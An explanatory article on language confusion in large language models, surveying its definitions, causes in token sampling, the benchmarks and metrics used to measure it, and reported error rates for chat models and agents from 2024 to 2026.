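# Language confusion and unrequested language switching in AI model outputs

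## What does it mean for a model to answer in the wrong language?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write in dozens of languages, and they sometimes use the wrong one. Someone who asks a question in Arabic may get an answer in English, an answer that starts in Arabic and switches to English a few lines later, or an Arabic answer with one English word in the middle of a sentence. Since 2024, researchers have used the term "language confusion" for cases where a model mistakenly uses a language other than the one the user requested or the context implies. The requested or implied language is called the target language.

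The name and the Arabic example come from *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024), which sorts the error by how much of the answer it affects. In full-response confusion, the entire answer is in the wrong language. In line-level confusion, only some lines are. In word-level confusion, the error is a stray word or phrase, which the paper illustrates by putting the Chinese word for "experience" into an English sentence about jarring user experiences. A reader who knows no English can't use an answer written entirely in English, but can usually get past a single English word unless it is essential to the meaning. Single-word errors are also harder to detect, because a program that guesses the main language of an answer will miss them.

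An answer is in the wrong language if it isn't in the language the user wanted, which users convey in two ways. A German speaker who asks in German how to calculate the Gini index expects an answer in German without saying so. Marchisio and colleagues call this the monolingual setting. In their cross-lingual setting, the user writes in one language and explicitly asks for an answer in another, for instance by ending a long English prompt with an instruction to reply in Turkish. Their cross-lingual prompts are all in English, so when a model wrongly answers in English, it is unclear whether it tends to use English in general or is just copying the language of the prompt.

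*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026), a study of how well models carry skills between languages, treats language confusion as more basic than answer quality, because an answer in the wrong language contains no text in the right language to grade. That is fair for a test of Turkish writing, but the content of such an answer can still be correct. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) put an irrelevant Hindi sentence before English trivia questions and had that sentence tell the model to ignore it. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, then used Hindi script in 58.2% of its answers. The researchers read those answers by hand and found that, of 148 questions the model had got right without the Hindi sentence, it still got 120 right, with answers such as "Colombia" spelled in Hindi letters. Automatic scoring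 had counted all 120 as errors.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can be in a different language from the answer. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, therefore score the two separately. They told models to reason and answer in the language of a maths problem. When given Arabic problems, one Qwen3 model from Alibaba never reasoned in Arabic at any level of difficulty, but at least 90% of its answers were in Arabic even on the hardest problems. Whether that model shows language confusion depends on whether one counts its reasoning or only its answers.

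### Mixing that is not an error

Bilingual people often alternate between languages naturally and on purpose, which linguists call code-switching. This is not a mistake, but it can look the same as language confusion. An English word in a Hindi sentence could be either, depending on what the user wanted. Some researchers also call the error "unexpected code-switching", which makes the two easier to mix up. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses this term, but avoids having to judge intent by choosing prompts whose answers should contain no text in a given language. Any such text is then an error, whereas errors are harder to identify outside a test.

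When a user code-switches, or mixes languages in a prompt, people do not always agree on which language the answer should be in. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of mixed Korean and English prompts, includes the question "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트 before the main 운동?" The Korean words mean "warm-up set" and "exercise". English supplies the grammar, so the benchmark expects an English answer, which may repeat the Korean terms. Starting from 299 source prompts, the researchers ended up with 258 English-framed questions on which at least two annotators agreed about the expected language. If people can't agree on the expected language, it makes little sense to call a model confused for choosing either one.

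Borrowed terms are easier to judge, but only for a human. Marchisio and colleagues point out that Japanese writers use the English acronym "AI" in Japanese sentences. They also found Command R, a Cohere model, inserting the English word "called" into a Chinese answer. Both cases put Latin letters in East Asian text, but only "called" is an error. Quotations raise the same difficulty with longer passages. An English explanation of a Russian proverb has to include the proverb in Russian. If the explanation continues in Russian after the quotation, that is language confusion, but a program that only looks for Cyrillic letters will flag both the proverb and the error.

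Computer code mixes languages by design. A Chinese speaker who asks for a Python program will get English keywords, because Python has no others. The comments, which programmers write for human readers, could reasonably be in Chinese or English, and the prompt often doesn't specify which. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) list technical terms, explanations of foreign phrases and code with Chinese comments among the legitimate mixtures, and conclude that simply forcing a model to stay in one language will not work.

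Translation requests name their target language, so an English prompt that asks for Hindi should produce Hindi. Editing requests usually don't. If a user pastes an English draft and asks in Korean for improvements, the improved draft should be in English, but if the user asks in Korean whether an AI wrote the draft, the answer should be in Korean. A good answer may also use both languages, as when an edited English draft opens with a remark in Korean, so Oh and colleagues separated such remarks from the draft before checking its language. They found that users named the desired output language in only 45 of 335 real conversations that mixed Korean and English.

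### Earlier names for the same error

Machine translation systems made this error before chatbots did. A single network can translate between many languages if a marker before each sentence specifies the output language. For *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation* (2020), Zhang, Williams and colleagues trained such systems on about 55 million sentence pairs in 100 languages. Every pair had English on one side, so the training data never matched French with German. When the researchers asked for German translations of French sentences, one sentence came back in French, unchanged. Another came out as "Les Member States have been consultedés and have approved this proposal." They called this off-target translation and attributed it to the lack of direct training pairs.

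Wrong-language answers also appeared in research on cross-lingual transfer, in which a model learns a task in one language and then performs it in others. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation* (2022), for example, studied models that learned to summarize from English examples and then had to summarize in other languages. Xue, Constant and colleagues had already described the problem in *mT5* (2020), a paper on a Google model covering 101 languages. They trained the model to answer English questions by copying a phrase from a passage, then tested it in other languages. Where the Spanish answer was "seis años", the model wrote "six years". More often, it produced only a token or two of English before returning to the right language. In one Russian answer, the word for "chloroplast" began in Latin letters and ended in Cyrillic.

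Xue and colleagues called this "accidental translation". Three years later, *mmT5* (Pfeiffer, Piccinno and colleagues, 2023) instead used the term "source language hallucination" for text with the correct meaning in the wrong language. On one summarization task, mT5's output had been in the target language only 7% of the time. *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?* (Li and Murray, 2023) still used "accidental translation".

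The term "source language hallucination" implies that the model learned the task in one particular language, the source language. A general chatbot learns its tasks from text in many languages at once, and Marchisio and colleagues cited this lack of a source language as one way their subject differed from earlier work. They also examined the language of parts of a response, which previous studies of chatbots had not done. The drawback of their broader term, "language confusion", is that it describes a symptom without identifying a cause, whereas the older terms came from settings where the language that dominated training was the obvious likely cause.

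### How a model picks its next word

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens that all its languages share. In the *Language Confusion Gate* paper, Zhang and colleagues counted 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, of which 94,666 are in Latin script, 27,658 are in Chinese or Japanese characters, 19,257 are in all other scripts, and the rest are symbols. Because the vocabulary is shared, Chinese tokens are candidates at every step, even when the model is answering in Arabic.

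At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that operators can adjust. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top candidates, and a high one spreads it out. Many systems then use nucleus sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to some share p, rescales their probabilities, and draws one token at random.

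Marchisio and colleagues give a toy example in which a model has to continue the phrase "the quick brown". Five candidates have these scores: "fox" 0.75, "dog" 0.20, "cube" −0.10, the Chinese word for fox −0.20, and "after" −0.30. At a temperature of 1, "fox" gets a probability of 36.5% and the Chinese word 14.1%. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.75 keeps the most likely candidates until their combined probability reaches 75%. Here it keeps the top four, and after rescaling the Chinese word has a 16.2% chance of appearing in an English sentence. If the temperature is lowered to 0.3 and the scores stay the same, "fox" alone has a probability of 77.5%, so it is the only candidate kept and the Chinese word can no longer appear.

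The confusion point is the position where a model picks a token from the wrong language. That token becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one, so the model may return to the target language after a single foreign word or continue in the new language for a whole paragraph.

The scores come from training on enormous amounts of text. Languages range from high-resource ones such as English and Chinese, which have a great deal of training text, to low-resource ones such as Swahili, which have little. Developers can reduce this imbalance by showing a model the rarer languages more often than their share of the data. Xue and colleagues drew text from each language in proportion to its number of examples raised to the power 0.3, so a language with 1,000 times as much text as another appears only about eight times as often. This correction has limits, because a model that sees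 the same text too many times starts to overfit, learning the particular examples rather than the language.

Language confusion affects high-resource languages as well as low-resource ones. Some studies find more of it in low-resource languages, but *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) found that translation between two high-resource languages went off target more than translation with one low-resource language in the pair.

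### Input languages and output languages

An unrequested language switch can be more than an inconvenience, because developers may rely on a model staying in its language when they argue that it is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a company has tested how its chatbot handles dangerous or distressing requests, but only in English. It might restrict the product to people who write in English and claim that its tests cover everything the product will do.

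An episode at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, shows the flaw in that argument. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered entirely English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In one conversation involving suicide and self-harm, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka, and it still did so when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They traced the behaviour to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. Anthropic investigated this before release, so it doesn't show how often the finished model switches languages. But a filter that admitted only English prompts would have let all of those prompts through, and English-language tests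 of how the model talks about suicide would not have examined the Russian reply.

Real inputs also mix languages more than the filter assumes. When Oh and colleagues put Chinese phrases into English questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave the expected English answer only 8.8% of the time. The company in the example therefore also needs to state which output languages its safety claim covers. Evidence about what users type cannot support that statement, so the company would have to check the language of the answers.

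## How is language confusion measured?

Researchers differ on how much text in the wrong language makes an answer fail, so the same answer can pass in one study and fail in another. Several researchers started from the Language Confusion Benchmark, a set of prompts and scoring rules that Marchisio and colleagues released in 2024.

### The Language Confusion Benchmark

The benchmark covers 15 languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. It has 2,600 monolingual prompts and 4,500 cross-lingual ones, in which an English prompt asks for an answer in one of the other 14 languages. (The second figure looks rounded up, since 14 languages with 299 prompts each make 4,186.)

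People wrote 500 of the monolingual prompts for Aya, an open multilingual dataset. Another 500 are machine translations of prompts from the Dolly dataset, corrected by fluent speakers. About 1,200 come from Okapi, a collection of English instructions translated by ChatGPT, and native speakers of Spanish, French, Japanese and Korean wrote the last 400 for the benchmark. Nine of the 15 languages appear in only one of these sources. For example, all the German prompts are from Okapi and all the Hindi ones are from Dolly, so a difference between a model's German and Hindi scores may partly reflect the different prompts. Each of these nine languages has about 100 prompts, so a single bad answer lowers a model's score in that language by about one percentage point.

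For the cross-lingual part, the researchers took English prompts from Okapi and from ShareGPT, a site where users shared their ChatGPT conversations, and commissioned a third set of more complex prompts. The complex prompts have a median length of 159 words, compared with 15 and 18 for the other two sets. The researchers named the target language at the start or end of each prompt, or worked it into the request, as in "Generate an essay in Korean".

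Language identification software works badly on short or unusual text, so they then removed questions that a word or phrase could answer, multiple-choice questions, requests for lists, and anything that called for code, equations or HTML. They also removed questions about American parks, presidents and brands, because a correct answer in Hindi or Japanese might contain English names. This filtering makes the scores more trustworthy, but it makes the benchmark less like ordinary use, since people ask chatbots for lists, code and one-word answers.

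Each model could write at most 100 tokens per answer. The researchers split every answer at its line breaks and ran fastText, an open-source language identifier from Facebook, on each line of more than four words. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) explains that fastText represents a text by adding up numerical vectors for its words and for short sequences of letters. It then picks a language from the total. A stray word barely changes the total for a long line, so the line check usually misses it.

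A separate word check is meant to find those stray words. In Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese answers, it searches for English words listed in a dictionary file, excluding capitalized entries because these are often names or acronyms. In answers in Latin-script languages, it searches for any character outside that script. The second rule would flag a Spanish answer that Marchisio and colleagues reproduce, in which the word "epígrafes" switches to Chinese characters after "epígraf". Neither rule would flag an English word in a German answer or a Chinese word in a Russian one.

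### Pass rates

The benchmark's two main scores are the line-level pass rate (LPR) and the word-level pass rate (WPR). Let R be the set of all answers, E_L the answers with at least one line in the wrong language, and E_W the answers with at least one wrong word. Then:

LPR = |R \ E_L| / |R|

WPR = |(R \ E_L) \ E_W| / |R \ E_L|

The backslash means "without", and the vertical bars count the answers in a set. WPR leaves out every answer that failed the line check, because a line in the wrong language is full of wrong words and would otherwise count twice. The researchers combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, which they call the language confusion pass rate:

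LCPR = 2 × LPR × WPR / (LPR + WPR)

Suppose a model writes 200 answers. Twenty fail the line check, so LPR is 180/200, or 90%. Of the remaining 180, nine fail the word check, so WPR is 171/180, or 95%. The harmonic mean of the two scores is 92.4%, but only 171 of the 200 answers, or 85.5%, pass both checks. That share equals LPR multiplied by WPR, which is lower than the harmonic mean unless one of the scores is 0% or both are 100%.

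The harmonic mean is low when either rate is low. If a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and the last one entirely in Arabic, its LPR is 1% and its WPR is 100%. The ordinary average of the two is 50.5%, but the harmonic mean is about 2%.

An answer fails if even one line is in the wrong language. Marchisio and colleagues chose this rule because a single switch can make an answer jarring or hard to understand, but the pass rate doesn't show how much of the text is wrong. In the cross-lingual test, one Llama model passed on 30.3% of answers although 53.4% of its lines were in the right language. Longer answers are also more likely to fail. If the software mislabelled 1% of correct lines at random, a flawless model that wrote ten lines per answer would pass only about 90% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that models that stop early have an advantage. Models that split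 words into more tokens also have an advantage, because they produce less text before they reach the token limit.

An answer can pass a language check and still be useless. A model that answered every Arabic prompt with the same Arabic sentence would score 100% on a test that checks only language. *Mitigating Language Confusion through Inference-time Intervention* (Yunfan, Zou and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that assesses content quality as well as language.

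### Other ways to score an answer

Zhang and colleagues count an answer as confused if it contains even one character from a script that should not be there. They check separately for Chinese or Japanese characters and for Latin letters. This method requires no language identifier and works on text of any length, so it catches a Chinese word in a Russian answer that the benchmark's word check misses. But it can't detect a switch between languages that share a script, such as Spanish and English, and it flags "iPhone" in an Arabic answer as an error. *TLPO* (2026) applies a similar rule to whole words and reduces false alarms by exempting units of measurement, function names, email addresses and web addresses.

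*Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026) measures the share of wrong-script tokens in each answer and averages it over all answers. One Chinese token in a 200-token answer adds 0.5 percentage points to that answer's error rate, whereas under Zhang and colleagues' rule the whole answer fails.

**Labelling the main language.** The simplest method is to run a language identifier on the whole answer and compare its label with the target language. *LINGUAMAP* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) does this with LangDetect. It defines language consistency as answering "entirely" in the target language, but its formula compares only the primary language, so an Arabic answer with an English paragraph at the end would usually count as consistent. *IHDec* (2026), a paper about models that receive conflicting instructions, labels each answer from its first 500 characters, so it misses any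 later switch. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) runs fastText on overlapping windows of 100 characters and keeps every label with a confidence above 0.6, which can pick up a sentence in another language, though probably not a single word.

**Language Confusion Entropy.** Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, wanted a score that reflects how text is spread across languages. They label every line or word of the output and work out p(x), the share of the text in each language x. They then sort the languages into expected and unexpected ones and compute:

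H = − Σ (1 − p(x)) log p(x) − Σ p(x) log p(x)

The first sum runs over the expected languages and the second over the unexpected ones. If every line of an answer is in the target language, H is 0. If 10% of lines are in one unexpected language, H is 0.24 (with natural logarithms), and at 40% it is 0.57. Pass rates don't distinguish between the last two cases. Across eight models and 14 languages, line-level entropy had a correlation of −0.83 with LPR, so models that pass more often generally have lower entropy.

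Entropy measures how mixed the languages in an answer are, so it misses answers written entirely in the wrong language. If an answer to a Korean prompt is wholly in English, the English share is 1 and its term is 1 × log 1, which is 0. The Korean share is 0, which has no logarithm, so the calculation leaves it out. The total is 0, the same as for a perfect answer. Chen and colleagues give Llama 2 an entropy of 0.050 on Korean prompts and 0.055 on Spanish ones, so the model seems to do about equally well in both languages. But Marchisio and colleagues found that the same model passed the line check on 95.7% of Spanish prompts and on none of the Korean ones.

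The word-level version is also a problem because it requires a program to identify the language of single words. GPT-4 Turbo almost never failed the pass-rate checks on monolingual prompts, but its word-level entropy is 0.95 in Spanish, compared with 0.01 in Korean. This is probably because many short Spanish words also exist in Portuguese or Italian, while Korean words don't look like those of any other language. The metric therefore needs to be used alongside pass rates, which Chen and colleagues say it is meant to complement, not replace.

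Another language model can check an answer for language confusion and, unlike a character count, make exceptions for quotations, names or code. *BabelArena* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses a judge model instructed to make such exceptions, and a single passage in the wrong language fails an agent's whole run.

A language model's reliability as a judge depends on the language. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI models with GlotLID, a specialized language identifier built on fastText. It used F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a program misses text in a language or wrongly labels other text as that language. On 76 widely supported languages, GPT-5 scored 91.8 and GlotLID 93.5. On African languages, GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID 90.6. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but a study that uses a model to judge low-resource languages would still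 need to test it on those languages first.

Judges can also react to the language of a text when grading something else. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, had four models choose the better of two answers, then showed them the same pairs in Chinese or in a mixture of Chinese and English. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of their choices changed. The experiment tested judgments of quality, so it doesn't show that judges misidentify languages, but it is a reason to ask a judge about language and quality separately.

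### One answer under every method

Suppose a user asks in Russian how to make tea, and the model writes ten lines of ten words each. The third line has one Chinese word in it and the tenth is an English sentence. Everything else is Russian. Even if no detector makes a mistake, the methods disagree:

| Method | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Line check on the first 100 tokens | Pass | The English sentence comes after the limit |
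| Word check on the first 100 tokens | Pass | In Russian text it searches only for English words |
| Line check on the whole answer | Fail | The tenth line is English |
| Wrong-script characters | Fail | There are both Chinese characters and Latin letters |
| Main language of the whole answer | Pass | Most of the text is Russian |
| Language of the first 500 characters | Pass | The English sentence comes later |
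| Line-level entropy | 0.24 | Nine lines in ten are Russian |
| Strict model judge | Fail | One sentence is in the wrong language |

This answer would pass the benchmark as Marchisio and colleagues ran it. If the whole answer had been in English, it would have failed the line check, the character count, both main-language labels and the judge, but its entropy would have improved from 0.24 to 0. Two studies that both report a "language consistency" of 95% may therefore have found quite different behaviour.

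### What the tests leave out

The most obvious gap is short text. The line check skips lines of four words or fewer, so it would miss an English warning like "Do not mix these" in a Spanish answer about cleaning products. The word check would miss it too, because it is in Latin script. Part of the problem is that the language of short text is inherently hard to identify. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues discarded lines of fewer than ten characters from their dataset after finding that many were too short for meaningful language identification.

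Language identification software struggles to tell closely related languages apart, even in full sentences. In *CHALIS*, Tichý and Libovický (2026) collected 655 sentences that are correct in both Czech and Slovak, such as "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"). The four identifiers they tested always output a single label. OpenLID labeled 91% of these sentences Czech, while fastText labeled 62% of them Slovak. If a model wrote these sentences in reply to a Slovak user, OpenLID would flag most of them as the wrong language, and fastText would flag fewer than half. The sentences average only six words, so longer answers should be easier to identify, but a line-level check labels each line without using the rest of the answer.

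Language identification errors may also lower the benchmark's Indonesian scores. Eight of the models that Marchisio and colleagues tested averaged above 98% on monolingual prompts, and all eight scored lowest in Indonesian. Indonesian is very close to Malay, and annotators for CommonLID sometimes gave the same line both labels, so some of those failures are probably correct Indonesian that fastText mistook for another language. The models may also be worse at staying in Indonesian. Someone who reads Indonesian could settle this by checking the failed answers.

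Language identifiers also rely heavily on script. When Tichý and Libovický rewrote Russian, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Serbian and Macedonian text in Latin letters, the scores of fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID fell from near-perfect to zero. People write this way in casual messages. If a model did the same, an automatic check would report an error that the user might not notice. Automatic scoring similarly marked "Colombia" in Hindi letters as a wrong answer.

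The benchmark tests only standard languages, not dialects. If a user writes in Egyptian Arabic and the model replies in Modern Standard Arabic, the answer passes, even if the user wanted Egyptian Arabic. A stricter test would be hard to build, because human annotators don't always agree on which kind of Arabic they are reading. In CommonLID, they gave two different labels to 2,043 lines, and 1,218 of those disagreements were about the kind of Arabic.

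The benchmark also tests each question without any earlier conversation. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, runs fastText on every turn and finds that wrong-language turns become more common later in a conversation, mostly as switches into English. A single-turn test misses this increase and a 100-token limit misses switches late in a long answer, so both restrictions would make models look more consistent than they are in long use.

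### When the right language is unclear

All of these methods require the target language to be specified in advance. When a user mixes languages, someone must first determine which language the response should be in. Oh and colleagues asked people this when building OLA, their January 2026 benchmark of mixed Korean and English prompts.

The part called Simple started with 199 English prompts from the Language Confusion Benchmark and 100 Korean prompts from logged chatbot conversations. GPT-4o then produced mixed versions by inserting noun phrases from one language into sentences with the grammar of the other. Three native speakers of English and three of Korean judged which language they would expect in reply, and the researchers kept a prompt if at least two annotators agreed. This left 279 prompts with Korean grammar and 258 with English grammar. For over 92% of all prompts, the annotators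 said an answer in the wrong language would at least make them specify the language next time.

In a pilot round, annotators often disagreed about which language to expect when a prompt asked the model to write an essay, and they were influenced by whether the word "essay" was in English or Korean. The researchers rephrased such requests as questions to avoid this problem.

The Complex part covers requests where the expected language depends on the task, like the Korean requests about an English draft. It has 570 prompts with Korean instructions and English texts, and 540 with the reverse. The instruction comes before the text in some prompts and after it in others.

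Scoring is deliberately lenient because a good English answer may repeat the user's Korean terms, which a strict line-by-line check could wrongly penalize. FastText labels the language of each sentence, and the majority label determines the language of the answer. GPT-4o separates edited drafts from the remarks around them, and the researchers found five errors in the 652 cases they checked by hand.

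The five models they tested answered in the expected language 60.9% to 85.8% of the time on Simple prompts and 57.9% to 68.0% on Complex ones. For comparison, a model that always answered in Korean would get 52% on the Simple part, because 279 of its 537 prompts call for Korean. The weakest models were not far above that, and their errors were almost all of one kind. When the grammar was Korean, every model gave a Korean answer at least 97% of the time. When it was English, Gemini 3 Pro gave an English answer only about a fifth of the time, and even the best model, Qwen 2.5, managed only about three quarters. (Two tables in the paper differ by up to four points on these figures.)

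All five models almost always used the right language when the prompt named it, so their errors on the other prompts came from misidentifying the expected language, not from being unable to write in it. On the prompts with English grammar, their choice tracked superficial features, such as the proportion of Korean letters and the language of the last word. The Language Confusion Benchmark measures a different failure, in which a model uses the wrong language even though the prompt makes the right one clear. A single "language confusion rate" that pooled the two would be hard to interpret.

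OLA also counts intrusions from third languages. Among answers to prompts with Korean grammar, 5.37% on average had a sentence in an unrelated language and 2.54% had stray characters from one, as when a model wrote "colonialism" in a mixture of Korean and Cyrillic letters. The count excludes Chinese because Korean writers sometimes use Chinese characters legitimately. But Chinese characters in Korean text are also one of the errors that Zhang and colleagues set out to detect, so OLA's figures are probably too low.

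The researchers extended the Simple test to Chinese and Indonesian mixed with English and found the same preference for the non-English language. They checked the grammar of those prompts themselves but did not ask annotators which language they would expect the answer in. GPT-5.1's score of 8.8% on English questions with Chinese phrases therefore depends on the assumption that Chinese speakers would judge such questions as the annotators judged the Korean ones. The annotators also needed only a basic command of their second language. People who are equally fluent in both languages may mind a switch less, or expect a mixed answer, which OLA cannot score as correct.

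## How often do models switch language without being asked?

In 2024, the best chat models used the wrong language in about 1% of answers when users wrote in the language they wanted the answer in. In September 2026, newer models working as agents used the wrong language at least once in 10% to 42.5% of planning tasks, depending on the model. The second test is harder and stricter, so we can't conclude from these figures that models have got worse, but the rate does depend on the kind of work the model is doing.

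### Scores from 2024

Marchisio and colleagues ran the Language Confusion Benchmark on 12 models. The table gives line-level pass rates in percent. The last column covers only the complex cross-lingual prompts.

| Model | Monolingual | Cross-lingual | Complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Instruct | 48.3 | 38.4 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0 | 81.4 | 67.7 |
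| Mixtral 8x7B | 73.0 | 69.0 | 49.9 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 | 50.5 |
| Command R | 98.6 | 68.1 | 39.0 |
| Command R+ | 99.2 | 91.2 | 78.9 |
| Command R Refresh | 98.9 | 93.1 | 81.7 |
| Command R+ Refresh | 99.3 | 95.4 | 89.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.1 | 89.8 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99.3 | 90.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 | 82.1 |

Llama 3 averaged 46.0% on monolingual prompts, but its results varied widely by language. It passed on every English prompt and 98.3% of Spanish prompts, but on only 31% of German prompts, 10% of Vietnamese prompts and no Korean prompts, mostly because it answered in English. Llama 3.1 passed on every Korean prompt. One of the worst monolingual scores became one of the best within a single release, so the Llama 3 figures are mainly of historical interest.

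Every model did worse when an English prompt asked for another language. Llama 3.1, which had no trouble with Korean prompts, had a pass rate of only 51.5% on English prompts that asked for Korean. Command R+ Refresh had the best cross-lingual score, 95.4%. It is made by Cohere, where Marchisio and colleagues work.

Models failed most often on complex prompts. GPT-4o passed on 97.4% of the short cross-lingual prompts from Okapi but on 82.1% of the complex ones. Their greater length doesn't seem to be the reason, since the researchers found no clear pattern when they sorted prompts into three groups by length. The wording of the language request did matter. Command R passed about 85% of the time when a separate instruction named the language, but 69% of the time when the name was part of the task description.

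Stray words were usually less common than whole lines in the wrong language, but Mixtral was the exception. In languages with non-Latin scripts, 26.3% of its monolingual answers that passed the line check contained a stray English word, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

### Stray characters in translations

In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba published a test that an answer fails if it contains even one character from the wrong script. Their test set, FLORES-NO-LATIN, contains only English sentences whose human translations have no Latin letters, so any Latin letter in a model's translation could count as an error. They had 14 leading chat models translate the sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. They preferred this test to the 2024 benchmark because some of that benchmark's prompts call for mixed languages and its language identifier is sometimes wrong.

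| Model | Answers with Chinese or Japanese characters (%) | Answers with Latin letters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.04 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.04 | 1.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.14 | 1.31 |
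| Grok 4 | 0.18 | 1.21 |
| Doubao 1.6 | 0.99 | 1.74 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.92 | 4.68 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 2.27 | 5.07 |

These percentages all fit a test of about 2,800 translations per model. If that is right, GPT-5-Chat put Chinese or Japanese characters into 16 translations and Latin letters into 19, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.04% is a single translation. Chance could easily explain the differences among the cleanest models, but not the gap between them and the two Qwen models, which are Alibaba's own. Larger or newer models were not reliably cleaner. The larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worse than the version from March.

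Some of the Latin-script errors are debatable, such as a name that the human translator spelled in Arabic letters and the model left in Latin ones. Zhang and colleagues also couldn't tell whether any of the companies block wrong-language tokens while the model writes. If some do, their low rates are for the product, not the underlying model.

The rate also varies by task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, put Chinese or Japanese characters in 4.5% of its translations and 1.67% of its answers to a set of knowledge questions, though the two tests covered partly different languages.

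### Agents working in 23 languages

An agent works through a task in many steps and calls tools such as a search engine or a booking system, so it has many chances to write in the wrong language. *BabelArena*, published in September 2026 by a team at Alibaba and several universities, has the most recent figures for leading models. The researchers adapted 699 tasks from four existing benchmarks to 23 languages, translating the instructions, tool descriptions and databases. They ran five models three times on each task at temperature 0, so random sampling is not a good explanation for the switches.

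Another model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, judged each run. It read everything the agent wrote for the user, including replies, remarks before tool calls and documents, but not the agent's private reasoning or the tool calls themselves. A run failed if it contained even one passage in the wrong language, apart from exceptions such as ordinary loanwords and English labels that the output format required. The researchers don't report how often the judge agreed with human readers, which leaves some doubt about its judgments in languages such as Lao and Khmer.

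The table shows the percentage of runs that passed. "Services" covers food delivery, shops and travel bookings, "planning" covers trips and shopping lists with many constraints, and "customer service" involves a simulated customer and company policies. The last family mixes office and media tasks.

| Model | Services | Planning | Customer service | Mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5 | 61.8 | 95.0 | 96.3 |
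| GPT-5.6 Terra | 99.1 | 90.0 | 82.5 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.9 | 74.3 | 86.2 | 98.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 98.6 | 57.5 | 92.8 | 98.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 94.7 | 75.8 | 87.6 | 88.7 |

Four of the five models were worst at staying in the right language on planning tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra was the best of the five on planning but the worst on customer service, so no model was the most consistent on every type of task. Staying in the right language had little to do with being good at the task. Qwen 3.8 Max solved the most planning tasks (46.0%) but wrote something in the wrong language in about a quarter of its planning runs.

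The researchers labelled the switches in 2,000 failed runs from the planning and mixed families, and 91.2% of the switches were into English. They then read 20 runs from each family by hand. In the mixed tasks, agents commonly wrote a short English remark, such as "Let me check the weather now", before calling a tool. In planning, 13 of the 20 agents introduced the finished plan with a similar English sentence.

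This makes the planning scores less alarming than they look. Qwen 3.7 Max failed the language check on 42.5% of its planning runs, but in some of those runs a Thai user might have seen one English sentence followed by a complete plan in Thai. Because the estimate comes from a sample of only 20, the true share of failures with such an introduction could plausibly be anywhere between 40% and 85%. The judge also estimated how much of each run's text was in the right language, which would have helped here, but the score doesn't include that estimate.

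The researchers suspect that the English remarks come from the training data, though they didn't test this. The format of the travel plans may also contribute, since it requires English labels such as "Day 1:" and "Accommodation:". The judge doesn't count those labels as errors, but an agent about to write them may be more likely to start in English. Neither explanation clearly accounts for GPT-5.6 Terra's poor result in customer service, and the researchers didn't label switches in that family.

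They also sorted the languages by how well resourced they are. The scores below average all four task families.

| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Drop from high to low (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.4 | 87.2 | 86.7 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.8 | 90.9 | 89.6 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.6 | 87.5 | 83.8 | 14.8 |
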